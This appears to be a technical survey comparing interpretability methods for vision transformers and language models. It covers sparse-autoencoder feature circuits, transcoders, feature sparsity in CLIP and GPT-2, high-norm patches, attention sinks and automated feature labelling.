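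The threshold misses the sharpest possible position detectors, because a feature active on exactly one of the 196 patches can score at most 0.03. It can also pick up features that depend on the picture's content. For example, a sky feature active on a fifth of the patches in the top half of photographs and on none in the bottom half would score about 0.07 and count as a position detector. Turning the photographs upside down would tell the two apart, since a true position detector would stay active on the same patches. The researchers report that position detectors were clearly separated from other features and that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

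The ViT has one type of feature known from CNNs and another known from language models. Both fit its design, since it processes images and, like many language models, receives positions as learned vectors.

### Finding a circuit

In the graph that Kim and colleagues build for an image, each node is a feature in one layer, and connections run from each layer to the next. Each layer also has an error node for whatever its autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The importance of the connection from feature u to feature d is

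I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the model's score for the class in question minus its average score across all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. In a made-up example, a green feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. Each unit of green raises an apple feature by 0.5, and each unit of the apple feature raises the class score by 2. The importance is 2 × 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 4, so returning green to its median should lower the score by about 4 through this connection. This is an estimate, because gradients are exact only for very small changes.

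To find a circuit, the researchers choose the k features in the last layer that matter most to the class score. They then choose the k features in the previous layer with the strongest connections to those, and repeat this step back to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked features by their total effect, including effects that pass through features outside the circuit.

A ViT-B/16 has 196 patches and a class token, so each pair of features has 197 × 197 = 38,809 possible connections between tokens. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens and compute only the summed importance. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, and a circuit takes a few seconds per image.

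Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, partly because of the attention and normalisation steps. The researchers reduce the noise with LibraGrad, which removes or rescales some of the paths along which gradients flow back. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) also found that gradient methods from language models transfer poorly to ViTs. On ViT-B, the simplest one was hardly better than removing connections at random. A method designed for ViTs kept nearly all the classification accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections, and its circuits were about a tenth the size of those from the best gradient method.

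### Feature circuits against neuron circuits

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's class score a circuit reproduces when everything outside it is set to its median:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

If the score is 10 for the whole model, 2 with everything set to its median and 9 with only the circuit left intact, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. Kim and colleagues measured faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images for 11 circuit sizes, from no features to all of them. They report the area under the resulting curve, so the percentages in the table summarise all 11 sizes.

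| Units in the circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, without gradient correction | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Neurons, with gradient correction | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, without gradient correction | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, with gradient correction | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Feature circuits are far more faithful than neuron circuits in all three models. In CLIP, even the best neuron circuits are only a little better than random ones. So a class score depends on relatively few dictionary features but on a large share of the residual stream's entries.

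Part of this advantage comes from the method itself. TopK concentrates the activity in a few features, while nearly every entry of the stream is active to some degree, so small neuron circuits leave out much of the activity. The error nodes may also help the feature circuits, because a single error node can carry everything the dictionary missed in a layer. As in the blind rating, features could outperform neurons even without superposition.

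A circuit could produce the right score through the wrong connections, so the researchers also switched off its features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. The average reduction was 54 to 55% for their circuits and 31 to 36% for random ones. The connections therefore reflect real influence, though random features also have considerable influence.

The strongest causal test used classes that the ViT partly recognises by the wrong cues. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, for example, and the circuit for one such photograph contained a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues used one image per class to find a misleading feature for each of seven classes, then removed it. They measured how well the class score distinguished pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The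 average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analysed the whole training set for each class reached 0.917. The labels for these features were evidently accurate enough to predict the effect of removing them.

### The Granny Smith and curve circuits

The researchers traced the three most important features in each layer of the supervised ViT for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. The features in layers 0 to 5 respond mainly to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it continues to the last layer, where it dominates the decision.

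This is roughly what most people would have guessed, so it is easy to accept too quickly. The three features are about a thousandth of the some 3,000 in the dictionary, and the 94.1% figure covers circuits of many sizes, so it doesn't measure how much of this decision the three account for.

The researchers also compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers. In each layer of the circuit, the feature most similar to one in the layer before was also part of the circuit, which suggests that the residual stream carries many features forward almost unchanged. Other features seem to be new combinations, though in one case the geometry is weak evidence that two features in layer 3 combine to make one in layer 4. The two had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the layer 4 feature, and their sum had a similarity of 0.62. Adding two perpendicular directions with those similarities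 would give 0.65, and a different layer 3 feature had a similarity of 0.68 on its own.

The same method can explain a feature instead of a class if m is the feature's activation. Kim and colleagues did this for a layer 3 feature that responds to the upper halves of curves. Colour contrast features in layer 0 combine into a line detector in layer 1. Line features combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and curve and line features together produce the layer 3 feature. Olah and colleagues had described the same sequence, from contrast to lines to curves, in InceptionV1. DINOv2 and CLIP also build curves from lines at different angles.

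This is better evidence of generality than the tuning curves alone, because the networks share the intermediate steps as well as the result. However, the match is between hand-assigned labels. Short lines easily combine into curves, so two networks might both build curves from them but combine the lines differently.

Position detectors also form circuits. A feature for the left side of an object receives input from a broad position detector, which combines two sharper ones from layer 0. It also receives input from an error node, so part of the explanation is missing. In CLIP, a detector for the bottom of the image combines with an object detector to produce a feature for the background below an object.

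### How circuits in text differ

Language-model researchers usually trace circuits through short prompts and keep every token separate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input using sparse features. In their cross-layer transcoders, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

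In one example, the prompt names a made-up National Digital Analytics Group and stops after the "N" of its acronym, which the model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate a feature for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these promote "DAG". This explanation depends on the order of the words, which the graph would lose if it were averaged over tokens.

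| | Text circuits of Ameisen and colleagues | ViT circuits of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A node | a feature on one token | a feature averaged over all tokens |
| Source of features | transcoders that imitate feed-forward layers | autoencoders on the residual stream |
| Attention | moves information, but the graph doesn't explain where tokens attend | combined with the feed-forward layer in each connection |
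| Main loss | why information moved between tokens | where in the image a feature was active |

Averaging does less damage in images because neighbouring patches often have the same features. But the Granny Smith graph can't show whether green and round were active on the same patches. A green leaf beside a red ball could also activate both. Recognising an apple partly depends on telling these cases apart. Kim and colleagues also point out that averaging hides how the class token interacts with the patches.

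Keeping the tokens separate, however, produces very large graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found about a hundred active features per token, and even short prompts could produce millions of connections. Removing the less important nodes reduced the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lost about 20% of the explained behaviour, but a typical graph still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A ViT's 197 tokens would make the graphs much larger.

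Researchers studying circuits in language models also start from a clear task, such as completing an acronym. An image classifier's only task is to assign a class label, and it may use different circuits to do so for two photographs of the same class. Kim and colleagues found that circuits for images of the same class shared more features in later layers than in early ones.

Neither method explains attention. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed while they trace a prompt. In their example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that it copied the earlier "Sally", but not that it attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. The ViT method estimates the total effect of one layer's features on the next, so it can't separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward layer.

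Some researchers try to simplify attention by training models so that each token takes information from only a few others. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this leaves fewer components between one feature and the next and makes the graphs easier to analyse.

Language-model circuits are incomplete explanations too. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced the feed-forward layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for only half the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the model had predicted the next token with high confidence. For each prompt they trace, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back so that the output matches the original model's exactly, but those errors remain unexplained.

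### Transcoders for vision transformers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, applied cross-layer transcoders to two CLIP models. The transcoders' reconstructions explained 85 to 95% of the variance on average, with 128 active features per token in most versions. The researchers then replaced CLIP's feed-forward layers with the transcoders and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes, where the original model scored 80.4%.

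| Feed-forward layers replaced | On the class token only | On all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing layers for the class token alone is a mild test, because all the patches still use the original layers and pass their information through attention. The last column is more informative. Small errors in the patches' early layers build up through the rest of the network and evidently matter a lot, even though those layers had some of the best reconstructions. The model with smaller patches, ViT-B/16, lost less, falling from 84.3% to 80.9% when transcoders replaced all 12 layers on all tokens.

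The cross-layer design also seems to help less in images. In language models, Ameisen and colleagues found that it raised the score for how completely features explained a graph to 0.61, from 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. In CLIP, ordinary transcoders did slightly better, with 70.1% against 68.9%, when transcoders replaced every layer on all tokens. These are different measures, but Chatzoudis and colleagues found a likely reason for the smaller benefit in CLIP. On patches, the cross-layer transcoders rebuilt each layer's output mostly from that layer's own features, so connections across layers added little. On the class token, they drew on features from many layers. The transcoders cover only the feed-forward layers, and the researchers leave attention to future work.

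In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used ordinary transcoders to study how CLIP and DINO recognise abstract ideas in icons. An icon for "angry" might show a red face and flames. Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire came before the abstract idea. The models processed icons containing written words by a different route, through features for text. Changing the intermediate features affected recognition of the abstract idea, so those features weren't just by-products.

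Ding and colleagues also average over patches, and their labels can hide polysemantic features. They label a feature only with concepts present in the icon they are analysing. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is labelled "red" for a red icon with no circle, so the features in a circuit can look monosemantic when they are not.

### Tracing pictures through a language model

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) kept the image tokens separate. They studied Gemma-3-4B, which turns a picture into 256 tokens and feeds them to a language model with the text. They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 feed-forward layers, then had people group the features of each graph into a readable circuit.

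In one experiment, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the phrase "This is the planet" to continue. They suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on Earth features that they had found with a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer then changed to Earth. Another circuit may explain why such models often count five fingers on a hand with six. Features for hands strongly activated the features for "five", which outweighed the features that count what is in the picture.

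These interventions used a version of the model in which transcoders had replaced the feed-forward layers. They confirm that the circuits work in that version, but the original model might respond differently. The graphs also contained many nearly identical visual features, which Yang and colleagues suspect come from using a separate transcoder for each layer.

Tracing a simple question about one picture took 20 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Finding what the roughly 1,000 features in a graph respond to took another 20 hours of computing on such chips, before anyone grouped them by hand. The ViT method takes only a few seconds, largely because it averages over tokens.

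## How many features are active at once in CLIP and GPT-2

Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Joseph and colleagues found far more active features in an image model than in a text model. In the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32, their autoencoders had 300 to 700 active features per patch. Autoencoders for GPT-2 small, whose residual stream also has 768 dimensions, had 20 to 50 per token. Joseph and colleagues report a ratio of 3 to 14, although these ranges allow ratios from 6 to 35. They suggest that the two models process information in fundamentally different ways.

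In every layer, patches near the centre of the picture had more active features than those at the edges. Joseph and colleagues think the centre contains more information. This is plausible because photographers usually put their subject there. Cropping the photographs to put the subject at one side would show whether the count follows the subject. Comparing central and edge patches is fairer than comparing CLIP with GPT-2, because the same autoencoder produced the counts for all the patches in a layer.

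The class token had few active features in early layers, about as many as a GPT-2 token, and many more from around layers 6 and 7. An increase makes sense because the class token starts out the same for every image, but the trend depends on the autoencoder. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released more than 80 trained autoencoders and their statistics. The class token's number of active features rises from 40 in layer 0 to 1,189 in layer 11 in the autoencoders trained on all of CLIP's tokens, but falls from 935 to 386 in those trained on the class token alone.

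### Sparse compared with what

| | CLIP patches | GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Active features (L0) | 300–700 | 20–50 |
| Features in the dictionary | 49,152 | 24,576 |
| Active share of the dictionary | 0.6–1.4% | 0.08–0.2% |
| Active features relative to the 768 dimensions | 39–91% | 3–7% |

The activation vector has only 768 numbers, so 700 feature strengths are hardly a simpler description of it, even though 700 is a small fraction of the dictionary. The *Prisma* autoencoders trained on all tokens have even more active features in the residual stream, from 718 to 2,068. Joseph and colleagues also counted 122,631 active features on the class token in an autoencoder for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. People had used that autoencoder successfully to steer the generator, so individual features can be useful even when L0 is extremely high.

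### Counts at equal reconstruction quality

CLIP's autoencoders use many more active features than GPT-2's, even at similar reconstruction quality. The GPT-2 autoencoders from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) explain 91 to 99% of the variance with 12 to 71 active features, depending on the layer. The *Prisma* autoencoders for all of CLIP's tokens also explain 91 to 99%, but the one for layer 2 uses 718 active features to explain 90.6%, while GPT-2's layer 10 autoencoder uses 54 to explain 91.1%.

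The CLIP autoencoders may use many more features than necessary. Joseph and colleagues trained two types on the class token, each with 49,152 features. One was the older type, which uses a ReLU and penalizes total activation. The other was a TopK autoencoder with k = 64.

| Layer | ReLU: active features | ReLU: variance explained | TopK: active features | TopK: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
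| 0 | 935 | 82% | 64 | 90% |
| 6 | 424 | 92% | 64 | 92% |
| 9 | 522 | 74% | 64 | 85% |
| 11 | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

The ReLU autoencoders had 5 to 15 times as many active features but explained at most one percentage point more of the variance in any layer. Their L0 is therefore a poor measure of how many features the class token requires. Their penalties were often tiny, as low as 10⁻¹², so they did little to suppress weak activations.

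Autoencoders trained only on patches show the effect of the penalty directly. About 855 features explained 99% of the variance in layer 9, and 829 did so in layer 11, but in layer 10, where the penalty was hundreds of times stronger, 89 features explained 72%. The penalty may also partly explain the trend across GPT-2's layers. Bloom used the same penalty in every layer, but activation vectors get longer with depth. Doubling a vector's length quadruples the squared error and only doubles the penalty, so the pressure towards sparsity weakens in later layers.

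Other image autoencoders have few active features. Fry's explained 86% of the variance in the class token of a larger CLIP model with 26 active features. A dictionary for DINOv2 explains over 88% with only 8 per token, a number set in advance. By contrast, the *Prisma* autoencoders for DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, had between 507 and 1,105 active features. The differences between DINO and DINOv2 are probably too small to explain a hundredfold gap.

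The choice of GPT-2 small also affects the comparison. In Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, 32 active features explained 68% of the variance in a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger language model, and about 100 explained 76%. CLIP's layer 10 falls between these, with 89 features explaining 72%, so comparing raw counts with Llama would not have suggested a tenfold difference between images and text. However, the autoencoders differ in design, and Llama's stream is over five times as wide, so its tokens are still sparser relative to the number of dimensions.

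Explained variance also misses errors that matter to the output. Bloom's reconstructions raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.3 to as much as 3.57, and a commenter who tried to replicate some of the figures got much worse losses. The losses in *Prisma* are hard to compare with these. They are 6.762 for the intact CLIP and 6.908 with a layer's activations set to zero, which is the loss from guessing among 1,000 classes. CLIP classifies far better than such a small difference suggests. *Prisma* probably leaves out the factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores, which would make all the losses nearly equal.

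### Why patches might need more features

Joseph and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the high counts: images may contain more information per token, CLIP's patches are large, patches and class tokens need different settings, and training methods designed for text may suit images poorly. The TopK results support the last explanation, at least for the class token.

To adjust for patch size, they divide CLIP's 500 features per patch by 20, because GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens and CLIP only about 50. The result is 25, which is close to GPT-2's count. But the number of features on one token doesn't depend on the longest text a model can read. Neuronpedia's online catalogue entry for one of the GPT-2 autoencoders, *6-RES-JB*, lists text pieces of 128 tokens, and using that length would give about 200 features per patch. Adjusting for patch size is still reasonable, because a patch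 of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, whereas a text token is one choice from about 50,000. Training the same autoencoder on a CLIP model with smaller patches would test whether patch size affects the count.

CLIP's patches may also carry information from elsewhere in the picture. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, fed image tokens into language models and interpreted them with dictionaries trained on text. They checked whether the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the box around that object. With one language model, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. If a CLIP patch that shows only sofa also represents the cat beside it, it will need more active features than it would for the sofa alone.

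The same experiment shows that L0 depends on how well a dictionary fits its inputs. Image tokens activated more features in the text dictionaries than words did, and the dictionaries reconstructed the image tokens less accurately. This held until the later layers in Gemma and in every layer in Llama. Kravets and colleagues then retrained the connection between the image encoder and the language model so that the text dictionaries could reconstruct the image tokens. The number of active features fell to roughly that of text from the first layer on, although the pictures were the same. The retraining may have lost some information, but scores on image tasks changed only modestly, and some improved.

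### High-norm patches and registers

A few unusual patches can distort these statistics. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that several ViTs produce some patch vectors with a much higher norm (length) than the rest. These vectors appear mostly on uniform background, lose information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. Joseph and colleagues attribute the wide spread in CLIP's L0 to such patches, but their plot is for layer 0. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) that the high-norm patches in a similar CLIP model appear only after the feed-forward part of layer 6, so the spread in layer 0 may have another cause.

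Where these patches occur, they can affect both L0 and explained variance. A longer vector gives larger scores, so more features may pass a ReLU autoencoder's fixed threshold. In a made-up example, 99 patches each have a squared distance of 1 from the average activation, and one high-norm patch has a squared distance of 900. An autoencoder that reconstructs the high-norm patch perfectly and outputs the average for all the others explains 900/999, or about 90%, of the total variance, but none of the variance in the other 99 patches.

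Jiang and colleagues traced the high-norm patches to a few neurons. They averaged each neuron's activation over the positions of these patches and selected the ten neurons with the highest averages. They then copied each selected neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norms moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange them in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect. The ten selected neurons have a clear function, but it has little to do with what a patch shows, so a researcher looking only at their top images might call them uninterpretable.

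Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 to see what high-norm patches contain. The classifiers reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet from a high-norm patch, 85.6% from the class token and 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image. A dictionary trained on all patches therefore has to represent two kinds of vector, and features for a dog may be active on an empty patch of sky.

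To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues trained the model with registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image and can hold this global information. Jiang and colleagues found that retraining is unnecessary. They added one token, initially a vector of zeros, to a finished model and moved the high norms there. DINOv2's score for labelling image regions rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. When they set the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%, so the model depends on the high-norm vectors. Registers also matter for dictionaries because some DINOv2 features are active only on them.

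### Attention sinks in language models

Language models have a similar pattern. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights normally have to sum to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no token is useful. Sinks often coincide with massive activations, which are a few coordinates with values far above the usual range.

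*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how huge activations are connected to attention sinks. One or two early feed-forward layers add huge values to a few coordinates of certain tokens. The residual stream carries these values forward until one or a few late layers cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In between, every layer first rescales its input to a standard length. With four coordinates and a standard length of 2, the vector (1000, 3, −2, 1) becomes about (2, 0.006, −0.004, 0.002), and (1000, −5, 4, 0) becomes about (2, −0.01, 0.008, 0). The other coordinates shrink to nearly zero, so the layer receives almost the same input each time. Attention heads can learn to use such a constant vector as a sink.

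But massive activations and sinks can occur separately. Sun and colleagues report that using a different normalisation removes the massive activations but keeps the sinks, and that one can suppress either without making the model worse at predicting text.

High-norm patches in ViTs resemble these tokens in that a few feed-forward neurons create them, they attract attention, and the model needs some token in that role. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) masked the high-norm patches, other tokens took over that role. Registers only move sinks from the background to the added tokens, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

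They can't have exactly the same function, though. In models like GPT-2 or Llama, the first token can attend only to itself, so it can't store anything about the rest of the text. A high-norm patch can attend to the whole image, and the classifiers showed that it stores a lot of information about the image.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) treats sinks as common to vision and language transformers. In models that combine an image encoder with a language model, it distinguishes sinks that come from the encoder from those that form in the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model made little use of the encoder's high-norm tokens. It instead used other image tokens as sinks, and these were almost identical across images. The two kinds of network seem to form sinks in similar ways but use them differently, and a token that is a sink in one may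 not be a sink in the other.

### Training data and dead features

| Autoencoder | Activation vectors in training | Features | Vectors per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP class token, Joseph and colleagues | 1.3 million | 49,152 | 26 |
| CLIP patches, Joseph and colleagues | 63 million | 49,152 | 1,300 |
| GPT-2, Bloom | 300 million | 24,576 | 12,000 |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | 40 billion | 16 million | 2,500 |

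The CLIP figures come from one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, each with one class token and 49 patches. Researchers can get more class tokens only by adding images. The photographs provide 63 million patches, but neighbouring patches often look alike, so they are less varied than 63 million unrelated patches would be.

A dictionary can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. Koriagin and colleagues note that if a feature occurs with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that it is missing from U samples is (1 − p)^U. A feature present in one image per million would have about a 28% chance of being missing from 1.28 million class tokens.

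Large dictionaries also tend to contain dead features, which are never active. In the *Prisma* ReLU autoencoders for the class token, fewer than 5% of the features were alive in each of the first four layers, but nearly all were in the last two. For patches, nearly all were alive in most layers but only 56% in the last. Joseph and colleagues see this as a sign that information moves from the patches to the class token. That may be true, but the penalties also varied between layers. Every patch feature was alive in layer 10, where the penalty on patches was strongest, but only 45% were in layer 1.

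The remedies for dead features are similar for images and text. Bloom used ghost gradients, as did Joseph and colleagues. These push dead features towards whatever the reconstruction missed. After someone pointed out a mistake in his version, Bloom concluded that much of the improvement had come from using a smaller dictionary. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error.

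### Scaling laws and a fairer comparison

Koriagin and colleagues measured how much of a text autoencoder's training data has to be new. When they trained on 1.28 billion activation vectors in total, counting repeats, a dictionary of 16,000 features needed 20 to 40 million different ones, and each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled that number, up to 160 to 320 million for 128,000 features. Beyond this point, reusing old vectors was almost as good as collecting new ones. They describe the value of repetition as

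N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

where U is the number of different vectors, R is how many extra times each is used, and R* is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 10, using 40 million vectors 16 times each would be worth about 350 million new ones, although the autoencoder would process 640 million.

By this standard, the CLIP patch autoencoders were trained on roughly enough different vectors but for too few passes, and the class-token autoencoders had far too few vectors. Kim and colleagues came closer to meeting it, with 50 passes over about 250 million tokens each from the supervised ViT and CLIP. But the law comes from text, and Fry's results suggest that ImageNet's narrow range may allow smaller samples.

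For images, Kim and colleagues fitted a law that Gao and colleagues had developed for language models. It predicts the reconstruction error from the number of features f and the number of active features k:

L(f, k) = e^α k^β f^(δ + γ ln k) + e^ζ k^η

The Greek letters are fitted constants. The second term doesn't contain f, so it is the error that remains for a given k however large the dictionary gets. The law explained at least 99% of the variation in error in every layer of the supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Autoencoders thus behave similarly on images and text, though this doesn't show that vision and language models have equally sparse features.

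Under this law, a larger dictionary can reach the same error with fewer active features, so L0 alone is a poor basis for comparison. A fair test would use the same type of autoencoder, the same dictionary size relative to the width of the residual stream, and enough data for both models. It would compare the number of active features, k, that each model needs to reach several levels of explained variance, with separate counts for class tokens, high-norm patches and the first tokens of texts.

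Autoencoders that reconstruct two models equally well may not find equally useful features in them. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained autoencoders on three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The larger models' activations were harder to reconstruct, as with language models, but their features matched known visual concepts better.

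## How features are named in images and in text

Someone has to describe a feature in words before deciding that it matches a known concept. Dictionaries have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use other models for most of this work. Image and text analysis differ most in practice at this labelling step, because the highlighted evidence in text is already in words, while for an image the labelling model has to identify which part matters and how specifically to describe it.

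### The labelling loop for text

Labelling usually follows the method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. One model, the explainer, writes a label, and the label is scored by how well another model can use it to predict activations. The label "boats" scores lower if the neuron is also active on "harbour", because the predictions miss those tokens, or if the neuron is active only on sailing boats, because the predictions are too high on ferries.

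The loop can still fail if the explainer is given the wrong context. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* described a language-model neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only the text before each token.

Better tools may therefore let researchers interpret many neurons that looked uninterpretable. By its most generous measure, the 2023 project found 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model is the same, so the increase must come from the tools and the criteria. Their effects are hard to separate because having "one main meaning" is a looser standard than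 having a label that predicts activations. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi similarly notes that Cammarata's figure of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, is not directly comparable with the 1.7%.

### Matching features to CLIP's text vectors

Features are easier to name in CLIP than in ordinary language models, because researchers can compare a vector from CLIP's image encoder with the vector for any phrase. TEXTSPAN, a method by Gandelsman and colleagues, does this for attention heads. From a long list of descriptions, it picks, one at a time, those that explain most of the variance in a head's output. This works only where the model's internal directions line up with its output space, which in a 12-layer ViT seems to happen only from about layer 9.

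DINOv2 and the original ViT have no text encoder. Researchers can train a text encoder to match the already trained image model, or train an adapter, a small network that translates the model's vectors into CLIP's. An adapter takes little compute to train and may not need captions, but its labels inherit CLIP's biases. If DINOv2 represents two textures differently and CLIP represents them the same way, the translation will probably lose the difference.

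*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* avoids translating the vectors by translating the images instead. For each neuron, it collects the images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the relevant part, and runs them through a CLIP-like model. The average of the resulting vectors, v, stands for the neuron. Each label t on a preset list then gets the score

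score(t) = cos(v, t) − cos(v, t₀)

where t₀ is the vector for an empty label. Suppose v has a similarity of 0.27 to "grass", 0.24 to "horns" and 0.22 to the empty label. The neuron becomes "grass", with a score of 0.05. If no label beats the empty one, the neuron stays unlabelled.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, some neurons that mattered for recognising oxen matched no label on the list. When the researchers looked at the images, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. All of these are easy to name, so a neuron without a label isn't necessarily hard to interpret. The paper describes neuron 179 of one layer as detecting long fur in one passage and Indian people in another. This may be a mistake, or the neuron may respond to both. A single average vector would be a poor way to find out, because it would blend the two meanings.

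### Captioning the top images

A vision-language model can write labels without a preset list. It is shown the images that most activate a feature, with the active patches marked by a heatmap or everything else covered, and describes what the images have in common. This is the closest equivalent of the loop used for text, but the model can easily describe the wrong part of the picture. When researchers showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs in which the feature was active on the leaves, it kept answering that the heatmap highlighted the frogs. Covering the frogs often left too little context for it to recognise anything.

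Even when the explainer uses the right part of an image, its label for a feature can be too broad or too narrow. Kravets and colleagues point out that a "dog" feature might represent dogs in general, one breed, or what the dog is doing. Text labels have the same problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a text feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also activate on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no logical connection to God.

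One way to check a label for an image feature is to give the label to an image generator and see whether the feature responds to the resulting images. But the generator may produce images of a kind that was rare in the network's training data. For one feature that responded to ships, the generator produced cartoon ships from the label "image of a ship". If the feature doesn't respond to these, the label could still be right.

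Near misses test a label better, as the cat-and-car neuron shows. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointy objects. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Unlike "sleek", "pointy" correctly includes some unexpected cases and excludes others. If further tests support this label, the best-known polysemantic neuron may have seemed polysemantic partly because nobody had found the right word for what it detects. A handful of examples can't settle this, though. "Pointy" is a very broad label, and it should also predict how the neuron responds to cacti, church spires and forks.

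Captions of the top images also miss weaker responses. Cammarata describes a Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump, and says the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A label based on the strongest examples would be too narrow for these neurons but not wrong, while it would be misleading for a neuron that switches to an unrelated meaning at low activation.

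### Steering on a blank image

In the experiment by Pach and colleagues, LLaVA wrote about pencils when they strengthened a pencil feature while showing it a white image. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the same effect to name features whose meaning nobody knows yet. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 features on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two vision-language models. To name a feature, they

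1. give the model a plain white image,
2. add α times the feature's direction to the vector of every patch, with a strength α that they chose using 500 features, and
3. prompt the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence.

A white image contains no frog that could affect the model's output. The method also takes little compute, because it doesn't require running thousands of images through the encoder to find the top ones. Ferrando and colleagues compared it with captioning the top five images, and with a combination in which they strengthened the feature while the model processed those five images.

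Two of their measures are especially useful. For the overlap score, a segmentation program marks the part of an image that fits the label. The score is the number of patches that are both marked and active, divided by the number that are marked, active or both. If the program marks 20 patches, the feature is active on 30, and 10 are both, the score is 10/40 = 0.25. For the ranking score, an image generator makes images of what the label describes. The score is the probability that one of these images activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the results for Gemma 3.

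| Source of the label | Overlap, middle layer | Ranking, middle layer | Overlap, later layer | Ranking, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.204 | 0.773 |
| Captioning, inactive patches covered | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.194 | 0.782 |
| Captioning, heatmap | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.186 | 0.857 |
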